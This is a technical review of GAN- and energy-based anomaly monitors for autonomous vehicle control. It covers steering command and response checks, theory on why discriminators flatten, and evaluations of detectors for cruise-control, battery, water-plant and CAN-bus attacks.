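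How often this matters depends on the route. Balesni and colleagues argue that following a road with steering alone involves too few real choices for energy-based models to benefit from being able to represent several. A parabola may therefore be good enough for most of a drive on a country road, although a monitor built on it would be least reliable at junctions and around obstacles. Two more recent works also deal with controllers that face several correct actions. *Exploring multimodal implicit behavior learning for vehicle navigation in simulated cities* (2025) is about driving, and *EBGAN-MDN* (2025) proposes an energy-based adversarial method for copying demonstrated behaviour.

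### The response check

The response monitor, which Patel and colleagues call the system-focused anomaly monitor (SFAM), is meant to detect when the vehicle does not carry out a steering command, even one that fits the camera image. It predicts the next camera image after each of 15 possible commands and picks the command whose predicted image is most like the real one. If that command is far from the one the controller sent, the vehicle has probably not steered as commanded.

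The predictions come from a four-layer version of PredNet, an existing network for predicting video. Each layer keeps a memory of earlier images, predicts its own input and computes the error in its prediction. The layer above receives this error as its input, and the memory of each higher layer feeds into the layer below. The lowest layer predicts the image itself.

The network takes the last four images, each 120 by 160 pixels, and four steering commands, the last of which belongs to the image it has to predict. A steering command enters at the top layer, where the image has shrunk to a grid of 15 by 20 positions. The network copies the command to every position in that grid and attaches it to the error signal. The command then affects the predicted image by passing down through the network's memories.

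Training has two stages. In the first, Patel and colleagues minimise

0.1 · (average error) − SSIM(predicted, next) + 0.5 · SSIM(predicted, current)

The average error covers all layers and time steps. SSIM (structural similarity) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small windows, and equals 1 when the images are identical. The second term rewards a prediction that resembles the real next image.

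The third term penalises a prediction that resembles the current image. Two consecutive video images are usually almost the same, so a network could score well by repeating the current image and ignoring the steering command. Suppose such a copy has a similarity of 0.90 to the next image and 1 to the current one, while a real prediction has 0.95 and 0.90. Without the third term, the real prediction is better by only 0.05. With it, the two SSIM terms add up to −0.50 for the real prediction and −0.40 for the copy, so the advantage doubles to 0.10.

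The second stage uses adversarial training to make the predictions less blurry. Blur has the same cause as the wrong answer at the fork. If an edge could appear in one of two places, an image with a faint edge in both has a lower average error than a sharp image that may be wrong. Blur makes the 15 predicted images look too much alike for the monitor to tell the commands apart.

In this stage, the video network acts as the generator, and a new discriminator with nine convolutional layers evaluates its images. One of the discriminator's 16 outputs separates real from predicted images, and the other 15 estimate which steering command belongs to the image. The video network therefore trains to produce images that pass as real and show the effect of the right command. The 15 commands run from −0.24 to 0.28 for the indoor vehicle and from −0.52 to 0.56 for the outdoor recordings. Neighbouring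 commands are about 0.04 apart indoors and 0.08 outdoors, so the monitor cannot reliably detect errors much smaller than these gaps.

Patel and colleagues add one more term to the video network's loss:

KL(U ‖ P) = Σ (1/15) · log[(1/15) / P(s)]

Here P(s) is the estimated probability that the predicted image belongs to the steering command s, and U gives each of the 15 commands the same probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far P is from U. It is zero when all the commands look equally likely, and it grows as the estimate becomes more certain. With only three commands, probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would give 0.51. Minimising this term pushes the video network to produce images that the discriminator cannot assign to any command. The term is meant to make the network more robust to unfamiliar input, on the expectation that such images come from regions where the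 training data are sparse.

The extra term conflicts with another part of the same loss, which rewards images that clearly belong to one command. The monitor needs such images because it has to tell 15 predictions apart. Random weights between 0 and 1 balance the terms. There is no comparison of detection with and without the extra term, so its effect is unknown.

Steering is also hard to check because it changes the view only slightly from one image to the next. Suppose a car drives at 10 metres a second and its camera takes 30 images a second, so the car moves 33 centimetres between images. On a curve with a radius of 50 metres, it turns by about 0.4 degrees in that distance. If the image is 160 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, distant objects shift by about one pixel. That pixel is the only difference in their position between driving straight and taking a fairly tight bend, so similar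 steering commands are even harder to distinguish. Over half a second, the shift grows to about 15 pixels. Patel and colleagues use several predicted images in a window of time, which should help but also delays the alarm. When the vehicle stands still, its view does not depend on the steering at all, so the best match cannot be used to check the command.

### Reading the two alarms together

The two monitors give four combinations of alarm and no alarm. The table lists the most likely explanations, which follow from the design, not from a test.

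| Command check | Response check | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | The command fits the image and the vehicle carried it out, or both monitors missed a fault |
| Alarm | No alarm | The controller chose an unusual command and the vehicle carried it out. The command may be wrong, or it may be a correct choice such as the other branch of a fork |
| No alarm | Alarm | The command was reasonable, but the vehicle did not follow it, for example because of ice or a failed steering motor |
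| Alarm | Alarm | There are two separate faults, or the images are so damaged or unfamiliar that neither monitor is reliable |

The combination of alarms can help decide what to do next. If only the command check raises an alarm, the vehicle still responds to steering commands, so a fallback controller can take over the steering. If only the response check raises one, the fallback controller's steering commands may have no effect either, so slowing down is probably better.

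The table narrows down the cause but does not identify it. Suppose the camera freezes in the middle of a bend. The controller keeps computing commands from the frozen image, and they fit that image, so the command check may raise no alarm. The response check may well raise one, because the view has stopped changing although the vehicle should be turning. An icy road can produce the same combination, so the monitor would need other sensors, such as one that measures the vehicle's rotation, to tell a broken camera from a skid.

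### Two staged crashes

Patel and colleagues trained and tested the monitors on two sets of recordings. In the first, a person drove the robot vehicle through a corridor under varying light and with obstacles in different places. The second is a public collection from the online education company Udacity, recorded on highways and residential roads in daylight and clear weather.

A human driver created two kinds of fault by overriding the learned controller in the corridor and crashing the vehicle into a wall. In the "late right" case, the driver went straight where the vehicle had to turn right. In the "early left" case, the driver steered left where the vehicle had to go straight.

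Patel and colleagues used the same crashes to test both monitors. For the command check, they presented the driver's wrong commands as if the controller had issued them. For the response check, they paired the controller's correct commands from the same drive with the images recorded while the vehicle followed the driver instead. These pairs resemble data from a vehicle that ignores its controller.

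The design is efficient, but the two tests are not independent. In the late right turn, the command check must detect the difference between the driver's straight course and the right turn needed in the scene shown, while the response check must detect the difference between the controller's right turn and the straight course visible in the images. Both differences are about as large as the gap between the same two commands. This gap is large, so neither test shows whether the monitors would detect a small steering error that slowly takes the vehicle off course.

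The results are example images with plots. In normal driving, indoors and outdoors, the energy curve is lowest near the human driver's command. The examples include left turns, right turns and straight driving, and none of the images were used in training. For each crash, four images show the situation getting worse, and in the last two the wrong command is far from the curve's lowest point. In the response check, the best-matching command is similarly close to the real one in normal driving and far from it in the last two images of each crash. Another plot shows both monitors during the late right turn and marks when the deviation crosses the threshold.

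These examples show that both monitors can work, but not how often. Patel and colleagues report no detection rate, false-alarm rate or AUROC. They also don't report how they chose the threshold or how long before the impact the alarm came, so it is unclear whether the vehicle could still have stopped. They call the framework real-time but give no computing times, even though the response check has to predict 15 images for every new one.

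The number of crashes in each staged set is also missing. If there was only one crash of each kind and the monitor detected both, the true detection rate could still be low. Two detections out of two would rule out only rates below about 22% with 95% confidence, because a monitor with a 22% detection rate would catch both crashes about 5% of the time.

The outdoor recordings contain no staged faults, so the paper doesn't show that the monitors can detect faults on roads. The tests also omit most of the problems that Patel and colleagues built the monitors for: attacks, broken sensors, slippery floors, failed motors and mistakes by the controller itself. A human driver's deliberate error is probably easier to detect than a mistake by a controller that learned from the same data as the monitor.

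When a vehicle is about to hit a wall, its camera shows a view that careful drivers rarely record, so the discriminator's prediction may be poor. The large deviations in the last two images could therefore come from the unfamiliar view as well as from the wrong command. To separate the two causes, the tests would need to include correct commands in equally unusual views, such as a vehicle steering away from a nearby wall.

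Patel, Saridena and colleagues (2020) published a journal version two years later, *Learning-Based Real-Time Process-Aware Anomaly Monitoring for Assured Autonomy*. The design and tests described above are from the 2018 paper. In *Applications of Generative Adversarial Networks in Anomaly Detection*, Sabuhi, Bezemer and colleagues (2021) reviewed 128 studies collected up to June 2020. The journal version is the only one they list under energy-based GANs, and one of only two that look for abnormal decisions by a controller. Half of the studies worked with images, most often in medicine and surveillance.

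## Does a fully trained discriminator still separate normal from abnormal commands?

In theory, a fully trained discriminator does not separate normal from abnormal commands. Training pushes the generator to produce commands that the discriminator cannot tell from recorded ones. If training fully succeeds, the discriminator gives every recorded command the same score, and an unrecorded command may score no worse. A detector can still work in practice if its training stops before that point, if its design prevents uniform scores, or if its designer changes the losses.

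### When the generator succeeds

The three-command example shows how the differences between scores shrink as the generator improves. Drivers still go left, straight and right with shares of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The early generator has shares of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, a better one has 0.15, 0.7 and 0.15, and a perfect one matches the drivers. The table adds a hard swerve, which neither the drivers nor the generators ever produce. The best discriminator scores each command p/(p + q), where p is the drivers' share and q is the generator's.

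| Command | Early generator | Better generator | Perfect generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Straight | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Right | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Hard swerve | undetermined | undetermined | undetermined |

When the generator is perfect, the discriminator gives going straight the same score as turning left, although drivers went straight eight times as often. Losing that distinction might be tolerable, because all three commands are ordinary. But a monitor has to catch commands like the swerve, and the swerve's score stays undetermined however good the generator becomes.

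### The two EBGAN theorems

An EBGAN has the same problem. Zhao and colleagues define the end of training as an equilibrium, where neither network can reduce its average loss while the other stays fixed. Their Theorem 1 states that at any equilibrium the discriminator's average loss equals the margin m, and the generated commands have the same distribution as the recorded ones, except possibly for commands with a combined probability of zero. Theorem 2 states that an equilibrium exists and that the discriminator then gives almost every command the same energy γ, a constant between 0 and m. According to a footnote, this assumes that the data density is nowhere zero. If it is zero in some region, the energy there may take any value from 0 to m.

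The proof begins with a fixed generator. A command with recorded share p, generated share q and energy y adds

p · y + q · max(0, m − y)

to the discriminator's average loss. Between 0 and m, the slope of this expression is p − q. The best energy is therefore 0 if drivers produce the command more often than the generator does, and m if the generator produces it more often. If the shares are equal, every energy from 0 to m gives the same loss. Against the early generator, the three ordinary commands add 0.1m, 0.4m and 0.1m, a total of 0.6m. Any mismatch between the shares lets the discriminator bring its loss below m in this way.

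At equilibrium, however, the discriminator's loss cannot be below m. The generator cannot lower its own loss by copying the drivers, so the average energy of its commands is no higher than that of the recorded ones. The discriminator's loss is the average recorded energy plus m minus the average generated energy, so it is at least m. The shares must therefore match. The energy must also be constant, because otherwise the generator could reduce its loss by producing only the commands with the lowest energy.

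This last step makes the footnote's condition slightly stricter than its wording. If the swerve had an energy below γ, the generator could switch to producing swerves, so at equilibrium the swerve's energy must be at least γ. Dai and colleagues find a similar lower bound, with commands outside the data getting an energy at least as high as those inside it. The two energies can be equal, and then a swerve looks as normal as careful driving.

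The energies can also mislead before training reaches equilibrium. Suppose the generator goes straight slightly too often, with shares of 0.09, 0.82 and 0.09 for left, straight and right. The best energies are then 0, m and 0, which makes going straight the most suspect command. A real network changes too gradually to jump between these extremes, but late in training its energies may reflect the generator's small errors more than the drivers' habits.

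For a monitor that checks commands against camera images, the argument applies to each image separately, because the generator can change the command but not the image. In the earlier example of a right-hand bend, 90% of drivers turned right and 8% went straight, yet at equilibrium both commands would have the same energy. The constant γ could also differ between images, so a single alarm threshold could be too strict for some images and too lenient for others.

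### Why real discriminators can still work

The theorems assume that both networks can represent any function and that training reaches the equilibrium exactly. They also treat the data distribution as known, whereas real training uses a finite set of recordings.

Han, Chen and Liu (2020), in *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection*, use this last difference to explain why discriminators often detect anomalies in practice. They analyse the Wasserstein GAN, in which the discriminator outputs an unbounded number that is high for real data. The difference between its outputs for two inputs may not exceed the distance between them. Its training compares a finite list of real examples uᵢ with a generator that covers a continuous range. Han and colleagues prove that the best discriminator then has the form

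D*(u) = max over i of [ D*(uᵢ) − |u − uᵢ| ]

for every u that the generator can produce. The score falls with distance from the real examples, as a monitor needs it to. If drivers recorded steering commands of 0 and 0.2, and both score 1, then a command of 0.5 scores 0.7. An imperfect generator helps, because its mistakes serve as examples of anomalies. But the formula says nothing about commands that the generator never produces. Their scores do not affect the training objective, so the swerve remains undetermined here too.

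Dai and colleagues observed flattening when they trained small networks on artificial points in a plane. An ordinary GAN and an energy-based GAN without extra terms both generated convincing points, but their discriminators ended up flat across the area the data covered.

*Anomaly Detection via Minimum Likelihood Generative Adversarial Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Liu, 2018) describes how the discriminator changes during training. At first, the generated samples are almost random, and the discriminator learns a loose boundary far from the normal data. The boundary tightens as the samples improve. Near the end of training, the discriminator's output approaches 1/2 and detection gets worse. Designers can stop training before this happens.

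The best time to stop training is therefore somewhere in the middle, but the generator's loss does not show when. Wang and colleagues chose the stopping point by measuring AUROC on a small held-out set. AUROC can only be computed with known anomalies. A designer of a driving monitor may have only a few staged faults, and a stopping point that works for those may not work for others. Patel and colleagues do not report how they decided when to stop training their command monitor.

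### A discriminator that cannot become flat

The architecture of Patel and colleagues' command monitor may avoid the problem. On the simpler reading of their description, the energy is (u − f)², where f is a steering command that the network predicts from the image alone. This energy is a parabola in u, so training cannot flatten it. By the earlier algebra, f and the generated command v can settle only when both equal μ, the average recorded command, which ordinary least squares would also give.

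Adversarial training reaches this answer less directly, because the slope of the discriminator's average loss, 2(v − μ), depends on the generated command v and not on f. Suppose μ is 0.2, both f and v start at 0, and each training step subtracts from each value 0.1 times the slope of its own loss. The prediction f rises to about 0.28, and then both values oscillate around 0.2 with shrinking swings. With least squares and the same step size, f approaches 0.2 without overshooting.

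The generator's random input z makes no difference, because the loss is lowest at v = f for every z. At the resting point, the generator produces only the average command instead of matching the drivers' distribution as Theorem 1 requires. Theorem 1 does not apply here because it assumes a discriminator that can take any shape, and this one is restricted to a parabola. Its loss at the resting point is m + σ² instead of m, where σ² is the variance of the recorded commands.

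The final energy is (u − μ)². It rises as the command u moves away from the average μ because the network outputs a squared difference, regardless of the adversary. The energy does not depend on the variance σ², so it contains no information about how much drivers differed. A monitor of this type can safely be trained to the end.

On the other reading, the network also receives the command it is checking, and its energy can take almost any shape, including a flat one. The generated commands are needed to stop the network from copying its input, but the closer they come to the recorded commands, the less useful they are for training. The energy curves that Patel and colleagues published have clear low points near the human driver's command, which is consistent with a parabola but also with a flexible network whose training stopped early.

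### Restraining the generator

When Zhao and colleagues used an EBGAN to improve a digit classifier, they lowered the margin from 16 to 0 over the first 60,000 training steps. As the generated digits approached the real ones, the smaller margin reduced the pressure on the discriminator to give them a high energy. They then switched the generator off and trained the discriminator alone for another 120,000 steps. They had to search for a suitable schedule.

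The method also needs a discriminator that can learn without false examples. It uses a Ladder Network, an existing type that can also be trained by itself. A network that only has to rebuild one steering command would be unsuitable, because once the margin is zero, it can give every command zero energy by copying it.

Another remedy permanently prevents the generator from matching the data distribution. Suppose a generator goes left 30% of the time, straight 10%, right 30%, and swerves hard 30%. The best discriminator of an ordinary GAN then scores left and right at 0.25, straight at 0.89, and the hard swerve at 0. The scores still separate going straight from turning, and the swerve now has a definite score, the lowest possible.

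Wang and colleagues tried to produce such a generator by penalizing it for making normal data likely. They tested it on small colour photographs from ten classes, treating each class in turn as normal and the other nine as anomalies. The penalty raised the average AUROC from 0.647 to 0.657, but the plain GAN remained better for three classes. Averaging the rescaled scores of several discriminators raised the AUROC more, to 0.687.

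Both changes have drawbacks. The penalty requires an additional network during training, and Wang and colleagues warn that too strong a penalty disrupts it. Averaging requires running several discriminators for every image, although the benefit levelled off at about five. Han and colleagues likewise recommend training several generators and discriminators together, and found that three of each often gave a significant improvement. Patel and colleagues used a related low-density term, but only in their response monitor.

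### A second training signal

In ordinary adversarial training, the generator learns only from the discriminator. If some commands have lower energy than others, the discriminator's signal pushes the generator towards them and away from the data distribution, so the generator can stay at that distribution only if the energy is flat. Dai and colleagues addressed this cause of the flat energy by adding a second training signal that balances the first.

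The second signal rewards entropy, a measure of how widely the generator spreads its output. With c(u) as the energy, the generator now minimises

Σ q(u) c(u) + Σ q(u) log q(u)

where the second sum is the negative of the entropy. The minimum is where q(u) is proportional to exp(−c(u)). For example, suppose left, straight and right have energies of 2.30, 0.22 and 2.30. Without the entropy term, the generator would only ever go straight. With it, the best shares are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, which are the drivers' own. The generator can therefore match the data while the energy still distinguishes common commands from rare ones.

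Dai and colleagues prove that the two networks reach an optimum where q = p and c(u) equals −log p(u) plus a constant. The steering model of Balesni and colleagues would learn the same energies from its list of candidate angles, so learning them for a single steering command doesn't require a generator.

Other terms can replace the entropy. If the generator instead minimises half the sum of its squared shares, the energy becomes −p(u) plus a constant. Without the constant, the three ordinary commands have energies of −0.1, −0.8 and −0.1, and the swerve has an energy of at least 0. Adding such a term to an ordinary GAN does not have this effect, because the discriminator's best output still depends only on the ratio of p to q.

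The entropy is hard to measure because a generator network produces samples without their probabilities. Dai and colleagues tried two approximations. One moves each generated sample away from the average of its nearest neighbours, which requires a meaningful measure of distance. Such a measure is much harder to define for images than for steering angles. The other trains an additional network to work out which z produced a sample. On artificial data with 90% of the points in one cluster and 10% in another, this approximation gave the rarer cluster the lower energy. A monitor with that fault would treat unusual commands as more normal than common ones.

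Dai and colleagues also ranked 1,000 images of a handwritten digit, half real and half generated. The nearest-neighbour version assigned the highest energy to images that were strongly tilted or had extreme line thickness. This is encouraging, but it does not give a detection rate, because none of the images had been labelled as anomalies.

In *Adversarial Likelihood Estimation With One-Way Flows*, Ben-Dov, Gupta and colleagues use a generator that can compute the probability density of each sample it produces, so they don't have to guess the entropy. This restricts the generator's architecture, and the calculation still needs an approximation for images. They evaluated the quality of the samples and the density but did not test the method on anomalies.

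*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Diffusion Models with Energy-Based Models* (Yoon, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured what the entropy term contributes to detection. The experiment trained a diffusion model, as the generator, together with an energy function on points from eight clusters in a plane. The AUROC shows how well the energy separated these points from uniform noise. Even a perfect energy would reach only about 0.906, because some of the noise falls inside the clusters.

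| Weight of the entropy term | AUROC | Distance between generated and real points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.707 | 0.074 |
| 0.01 | 0.751 | 0.074 |
| 0.1 | 0.898 | 0.068 |
| 1 | 0.842 | 1.030 |

Without the entropy term, the generated points were almost as good as with a weight of 0.1, but the energy was a much worse detector. A designer who judged training by sample quality would hardly notice the difference. A weight of 1 was too high and drove the generated points far from the real ones. This is a small artificial example, so the best weight for a driving monitor could be quite different.

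### False examples without an adversary

Much recent work produces false examples without training a generator to imitate the data. The designer must then choose how far from the data these examples should be. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) aims for examples far enough from real data to be separable from it, but close enough that rejecting them is not trivial. *BOOD* (2025) uses a diffusion model to generate images near a classifier's decision boundaries. The paper reports good results on common benchmarks, along with two limitations: performance may suffer on data unlike the diffusion model's training images, and the method's settings can be hard to tune.

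Two other papers are closer to control because they deal with measurements over time. *Beyond Empirical Support* (2026) compares ways of choosing false examples for detecting anomalies in time series. Choosing the highest-energy candidate that met its constraints led to better detection than choosing at random or only looking for regions with little data. *Diffuse to Detect* (2025), which is about drones, makes synthetic anomalies by adding noise to normal data and trains an energy function to separate the two. Its false examples do not become more realistic during training, so they cannot flatten the energy the way a successful generator can. But they may not resemble the faults that occur in flight.

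False examples can also come from the energy function. *ReFP-AD* (Lendering, Akdag and colleagues, 2026) starts from stored points and repeatedly moves them a little towards lower energy while adding random noise. Training then raises the energy where the points end up. Like the entropy term, the noise keeps the points from all gathering at the lowest energy. The method uses image features from a large pretrained network, first transforming them so that they are less correlated and vary on similar scales.

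On photographs of industrial products, this detector reached an AUROC of 98.6%, but the result depended heavily on how the false examples were made. With 20 moves per training step the AUROC was 98.2%, and with 10 it was 54.7%, barely better than chance. On a second collection of product photographs, replacing the adaptive step sizes with a standard method reduced the AUROC from 97.3% to 75.3%. An older energy-based detector, MPDR, scored close to chance on that collection with its default settings and reached 86.5% after Lendering and colleagues tuned it. They could see these failures because the benchmarks contain labelled defects. A designer with only normal driving data would have no such labelled examples.

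The detector is also slow. For each image, it transforms the features in ten steps and then computes how steeply the energy changes around them. A monitor for a camera that takes 30 images a second has about 33 milliseconds for each one. Lendering and colleagues consider the detector better suited to offline inspection than to strict real-time use.

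## How have GANs been used to detect attacks and faults in vehicle control?

Researchers have trained GANs on recordings of speed, battery voltage, water levels and network messages, and used them to flag signals that do not fit the normal pattern. Some detectors caught nearly every attack their designers staged, but their false-alarm rates were often too high for a car. None of the studies reports a test against an attacker who knew how the detector worked.

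Vehicle signals contain far fewer numbers than images. Two seconds of a car's speed, acceleration and distance to the car ahead, recorded 30 times a second, make 180 numbers, while one camera image in the command monitor of Patel and colleagues has 49,152. The important information is in how the numbers change over time and relate to one another. A speed of 100 kilometres an hour and a gap of five metres are each normal on their own, but the combination is not.

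### Subtle attacks on cruise control

Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's acceleration to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. In *Detecting stealthy cyberattacks on adaptive cruise control vehicles*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2023) looked for attacks that change this behaviour without causing an obvious crash.

The generator and discriminator are trained only on recordings of speed, acceleration and distance from normal traffic. To score a new recording, the detector searches for the closest recording the generator can produce, as AnoGAN does. The alarm threshold is set using normal recordings kept out of training.

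All the traffic was simulated, with twenty cars driving around a 200-metre ring. Ten of the cars had adaptive cruise control, and five of those were under attack. One attack added random noise to the car's acceleration, another added noise to its measurements of distance and relative speed, and a third delayed those measurements by a second.

With two seconds of data, the detector caught all the attacks (a recall of 1.00), and 78% of its alarms were correct (a precision of 0.78). The reported accuracy of 86% fits a test set with equal numbers of normal and attacked recordings, in which case about 28% of the normal recordings also triggered an alarm. At that rate, a car that checked itself every two seconds would raise about 500 false alarms an hour. Six seconds of data gave the best result, but the false-alarm rate was still about 18%. Li and colleagues report "only a few misclassifications",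 which is hard to reconcile with these rates.

The attacks were also less subtle than the title suggests. The noise added to the acceleration had a standard deviation of at least 2.2 metres per second squared before the simulation applied the car's physical limits, whereas the simulated cruise control never accelerates by more than 0.6. The other two attacks barely changed the overall flow of traffic, but they could bring cars dangerously close together.

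*Detecting Stealthy Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles via Generative Adversarial Networks* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2022) also tested an earlier version of the GAN detector on real cruise-control recordings with artificial sensor attacks added. This version did worse in the 2023 comparison, where its false-alarm rate works out to about 50% and an autoencoder's to about 79%. However, the autoencoder also caught every attack, so its threshold may have been too low. The comparison does not include AUROC, which would have shown whether the GAN's score was better or only its threshold.

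### Recovering after an alarm

A GAN's generator can also replace signals that the monitor flags as unreliable. Vatanparvar and Al Faruque (2019), in *Self-Secured Control with Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Automotive Cyber-Physical Systems*, tried this on the battery controller of a simulated Nissan Leaf. The controller sets how much power to draw from the battery cells, and wrong readings could make it overcharge or drain them.

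Their conditional GAN works with six seconds of voltage, current and power readings, sampled once a second. The generator receives the first four seconds and random numbers, and predicts the next two seconds. The discriminator receives the same four seconds with either the real or the generated continuation. During operation, the discriminator's output is the anomaly score, and a score below the lowest value seen in training triggers an alarm. The controller then uses the generator's first predicted reading in place of the measured one.

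One simulated attack replaced sensor readings with random noise 20% of the time. The discriminator detected 83% of these attacks, while a generator trained by itself, with its prediction error as the score, detected 65%. The other attack swapped a battery cell for an inferior one. Vatanparvar and Al Faruque report that the discriminator could detect the swap, but not how often. They give no false-alarm rate. Their threshold guarantees no false alarms on the training data, but this is little evidence of how often they would occur on a new journey.

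The replacement readings were wrong by 21% on average, compared with 29% for the single generator. The generator predicts from the last four seconds of readings, some of which may already be false. If each second has an independent 20% chance of being corrupted by noise, only about 41% of four-second histories are clean.

The networks also keep training while the car is in use, on data that the discriminator has classified as trustworthy for a long time. This lets the monitor adapt as the battery ages, but it could also learn to treat a fault as normal if the fault develops slowly enough.

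### The same method in water plants

*MAD-GAN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) had already tested the search-based score on sensor readings from two small but real water plants in Singapore, one for treatment and one for distribution. In one staged attack, a false sensor reading showed a tank as 10% full when it was 76% full. The controller pumped in more water and cut off the supply to the next tanks, so the first tank would overflow while the others ran dry. Each reading in such an attack may be possible by itself, so MAD-GAN examines all the sensors and actuators together, 51 in one plant and 103 in the other.

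The generator and discriminator are recurrent networks, which retain information about earlier values in a sequence. A standard method first reduces the signals to a few combined ones, which the networks process in windows of 30 to 300 seconds. The score for each moment is a weighted sum of the reconstruction error and the discriminator's output, averaged over all the windows that contain that moment. Anyone who reuses the method should check the printed formula, which adds the two terms with the same sign although a high error suggests an attack and a high discriminator output suggests normal data.

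The false-alarm rates in the table follow from the published precision and recall and the share of normal data in each test.

| Plant | Setting with the best | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | F1 | 99.0% | 63.7% | 0.1% |
| Treatment | Recall | 12.2% | 99.98% | 98% |
| Distribution | F1 | 41.4% | 33.9% | 3% |
| Distribution | Recall | 6.5% | 99.99% | 92% |

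Li and colleagues report nearly 100% precision and recall for MAD-GAN on the treatment plant, but the two figures come from different settings. They also argue that false alarms are tolerable if the detector finds every intrusion. But at the settings with the best recall, MAD-GAN is hardly better than a detector that always raises an alarm, which would have a precision of 12.0% on the treatment plant and 6.0% on the distribution plant.

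MAD-GAN's more useful settings, those with the best F1, scored 0.77 on the treatment plant and 0.37 on the distribution plant, compared with 0.61 and 0.34 for an autoencoder. The encoder-based GAN of Zenati, Foo and colleagues, which had done well on network traffic, reached only 0.51 and 0.17. Li and colleagues attribute this to its networks, which did not model the order of events. Adversarial training by itself therefore gave no advantage over the autoencoder. MAD-GAN's recall also rose and fell throughout training without settling, so its results depend on when training stops.

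### Messages inside a car

A car's electronic units exchange commands and readings over a shared network called the Controller Area Network, or CAN bus, which Ghadi and Mohd (2026) describe in *Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle CAN Networks* as still the backbone of communication in modern vehicles. The bus does not check who sent a message, so an intruder with access can send false ones.

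Seo, Song and Kim (2019), in *GIDS*, recorded bus traffic in a real Hyundai Sonata while they injected attacks. The attacks flooded the bus with high-priority messages, sent random messages, or sent false messages about engine speed or the gear. The detector uses only the identifier that labels each message, and turns 64 consecutive identifiers into a simple image. A generator produces fake images of this kind, and the discriminator's output for an image of real traffic is the anomaly score.

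The discriminator detected between 96.5% and 99.6% of the images that contained injected messages, although its training data included no attacks. Seo and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers, each on one type of attack. The classifier trained on flooding detected 99.9% of the flooding and none of the other attacks. This is good evidence for training on normal data and generated examples when the type of attack is unknown.

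The published figures imply a false-alarm rate of 4% to 5%. The detector scores about 30 images a second when the vehicle sends nearly 2,000 messages a second, so it would raise more than one false alarm every second. Seo and colleagues warn that any false alarm can seriously affect the driver's safety. The detector also ignores the contents of the messages. If a broken sensor sends a wrong value in a correctly labelled message, the sequence of identifiers stays normal and the detector would miss the fault.

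### Why driving scenes were harder

In the signal experiments, an attack usually affected much of the window that the detector examined. In the street scenes that Habib and colleagues used to test GANomaly, an unusual object often filled only a small part of the image, which they give as one reason GANomaly failed. The score that flagged 3 of 957 unusual scenes also flagged 16 of 902 ordinary ones, so an ordinary scene was more likely to trigger an alarm than an unusual one.

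More recent work often extracts the relevant quantities from the images before looking for anomalies. *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (2025) uses separate detectors for the scene's appearance, the relative motion of two road users, and each object's path. *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios* (2025) combines vehicle signals with detected objects and lane markings. It had no labelled anomalies to test against and used a substitute, so its results are harder to interpret.

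### What fixed rules add

Some commands are wrong regardless of what the training data contain. Suppose a controller commands a curve with a radius of 50 metres. At 5 metres a second, the car needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R = 0.5 metres per second squared. At 30 metres a second it needs 18, about twice what ordinary tyres can provide on a dry road. A rule can reject the second command without examples of it, whereas a learned score may be undetermined without them.

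*AI-Enabled Low-Level Signal Anomaly Detection in Virtualized Electronic Architectures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a monitor that combines such rules with a recurrent network and checks commands just before they reach the actuators. The rules limit how far and how fast the steering may move, forbid braking and accelerating at the same time, and flag messages with irregular timing. For a window W of commands, vehicle measurements and message times, the combined score is

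M(W) = α · f(W) + (1 − α) · g(W)

where f is the learned score, g is the rule score, and α sets their relative weight. After an alarm, the monitor can keep the last safe command, bring the new one within safe limits, or hand over to a fallback controller.

A weighted sum can stop a rule violation from triggering an alarm. Suppose α is 0.7 and the alarm threshold is 0.5. If a command breaks a rule (g = 1) but the network scores it as normal (f = 0.1), the combined score is 0.37 and there is no alarm. A rule that describes a physical limit should be able to trigger an alarm by itself.

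The experiment tested only the recurrent network. It received steering, throttle and their rates of change from 400 simulated overtaking manoeuvres, and had to detect when the car's estimate of its own position was wrong. The network detected 98.6% of the moments with severe errors, defined as more than 1.5 metres, with a false-alarm rate of 0.032%. At 20 samples a second, that is about 23 false alarms an hour. It detected only 2 of the 14 moments labelled as warnings, where the error was between 1 and 1.5 metres.

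This network's false-alarm rate is far lower than the GAN detectors', but the comparison is unfair because the network trained on labelled examples of the fault it had to find. The rules would not catch a controller that drives straight on at a bend, because driving straight breaks no physical limit.

### Simulated attacks and deliberate ones

The attacks in these studies followed fixed patterns, such as random noise, a constant delay or a flood of messages, and their designers did not adapt them to the detector. The attacks on the water treatment plant date from 2016, three years before MAD-GAN. The detection rate is an average over the chosen attacks. An attacker who knows the detector could look for attacks it misses, so even a detection rate of 99% does not limit the harm that person could cause.

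Adversarial training does not close this gap, because the generator's loss rewards signals that look normal and contains no term for the damage they would do. Training therefore does not estimate how much damage is possible without an alarm. Seo and colleagues argue that their detector is hard to manipulate because a deep network is a black box, and Vatanparvar and Al Faruque expect competition with the generator to make theirs more tolerant of attacks. Neither paper reports a test of its claim. A more informative experiment would let independent testers study the detector before trying to evade it, and would report the worst harm that went undetected.

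### What newer detectors use

GANs no longer appear to be the usual choice for monitoring vehicle signals, and recent detectors for the CAN bus use many other designs. *GUARD-CAN* (2025) turns each window of messages into a graph and tracks the graphs over time with a recurrent network. *Temporal transformer CAN encoder with federated lightweight heads for anomaly detection* (2026) uses a transformer, and *CANMentor* (2026) pairs a large model with a small one. *An Anomaly Detection System Based on Generative Classifiers for Controller Area Network* (2024) models the distribution of the data, as a GAN does, but uses a latent-variable model instead.

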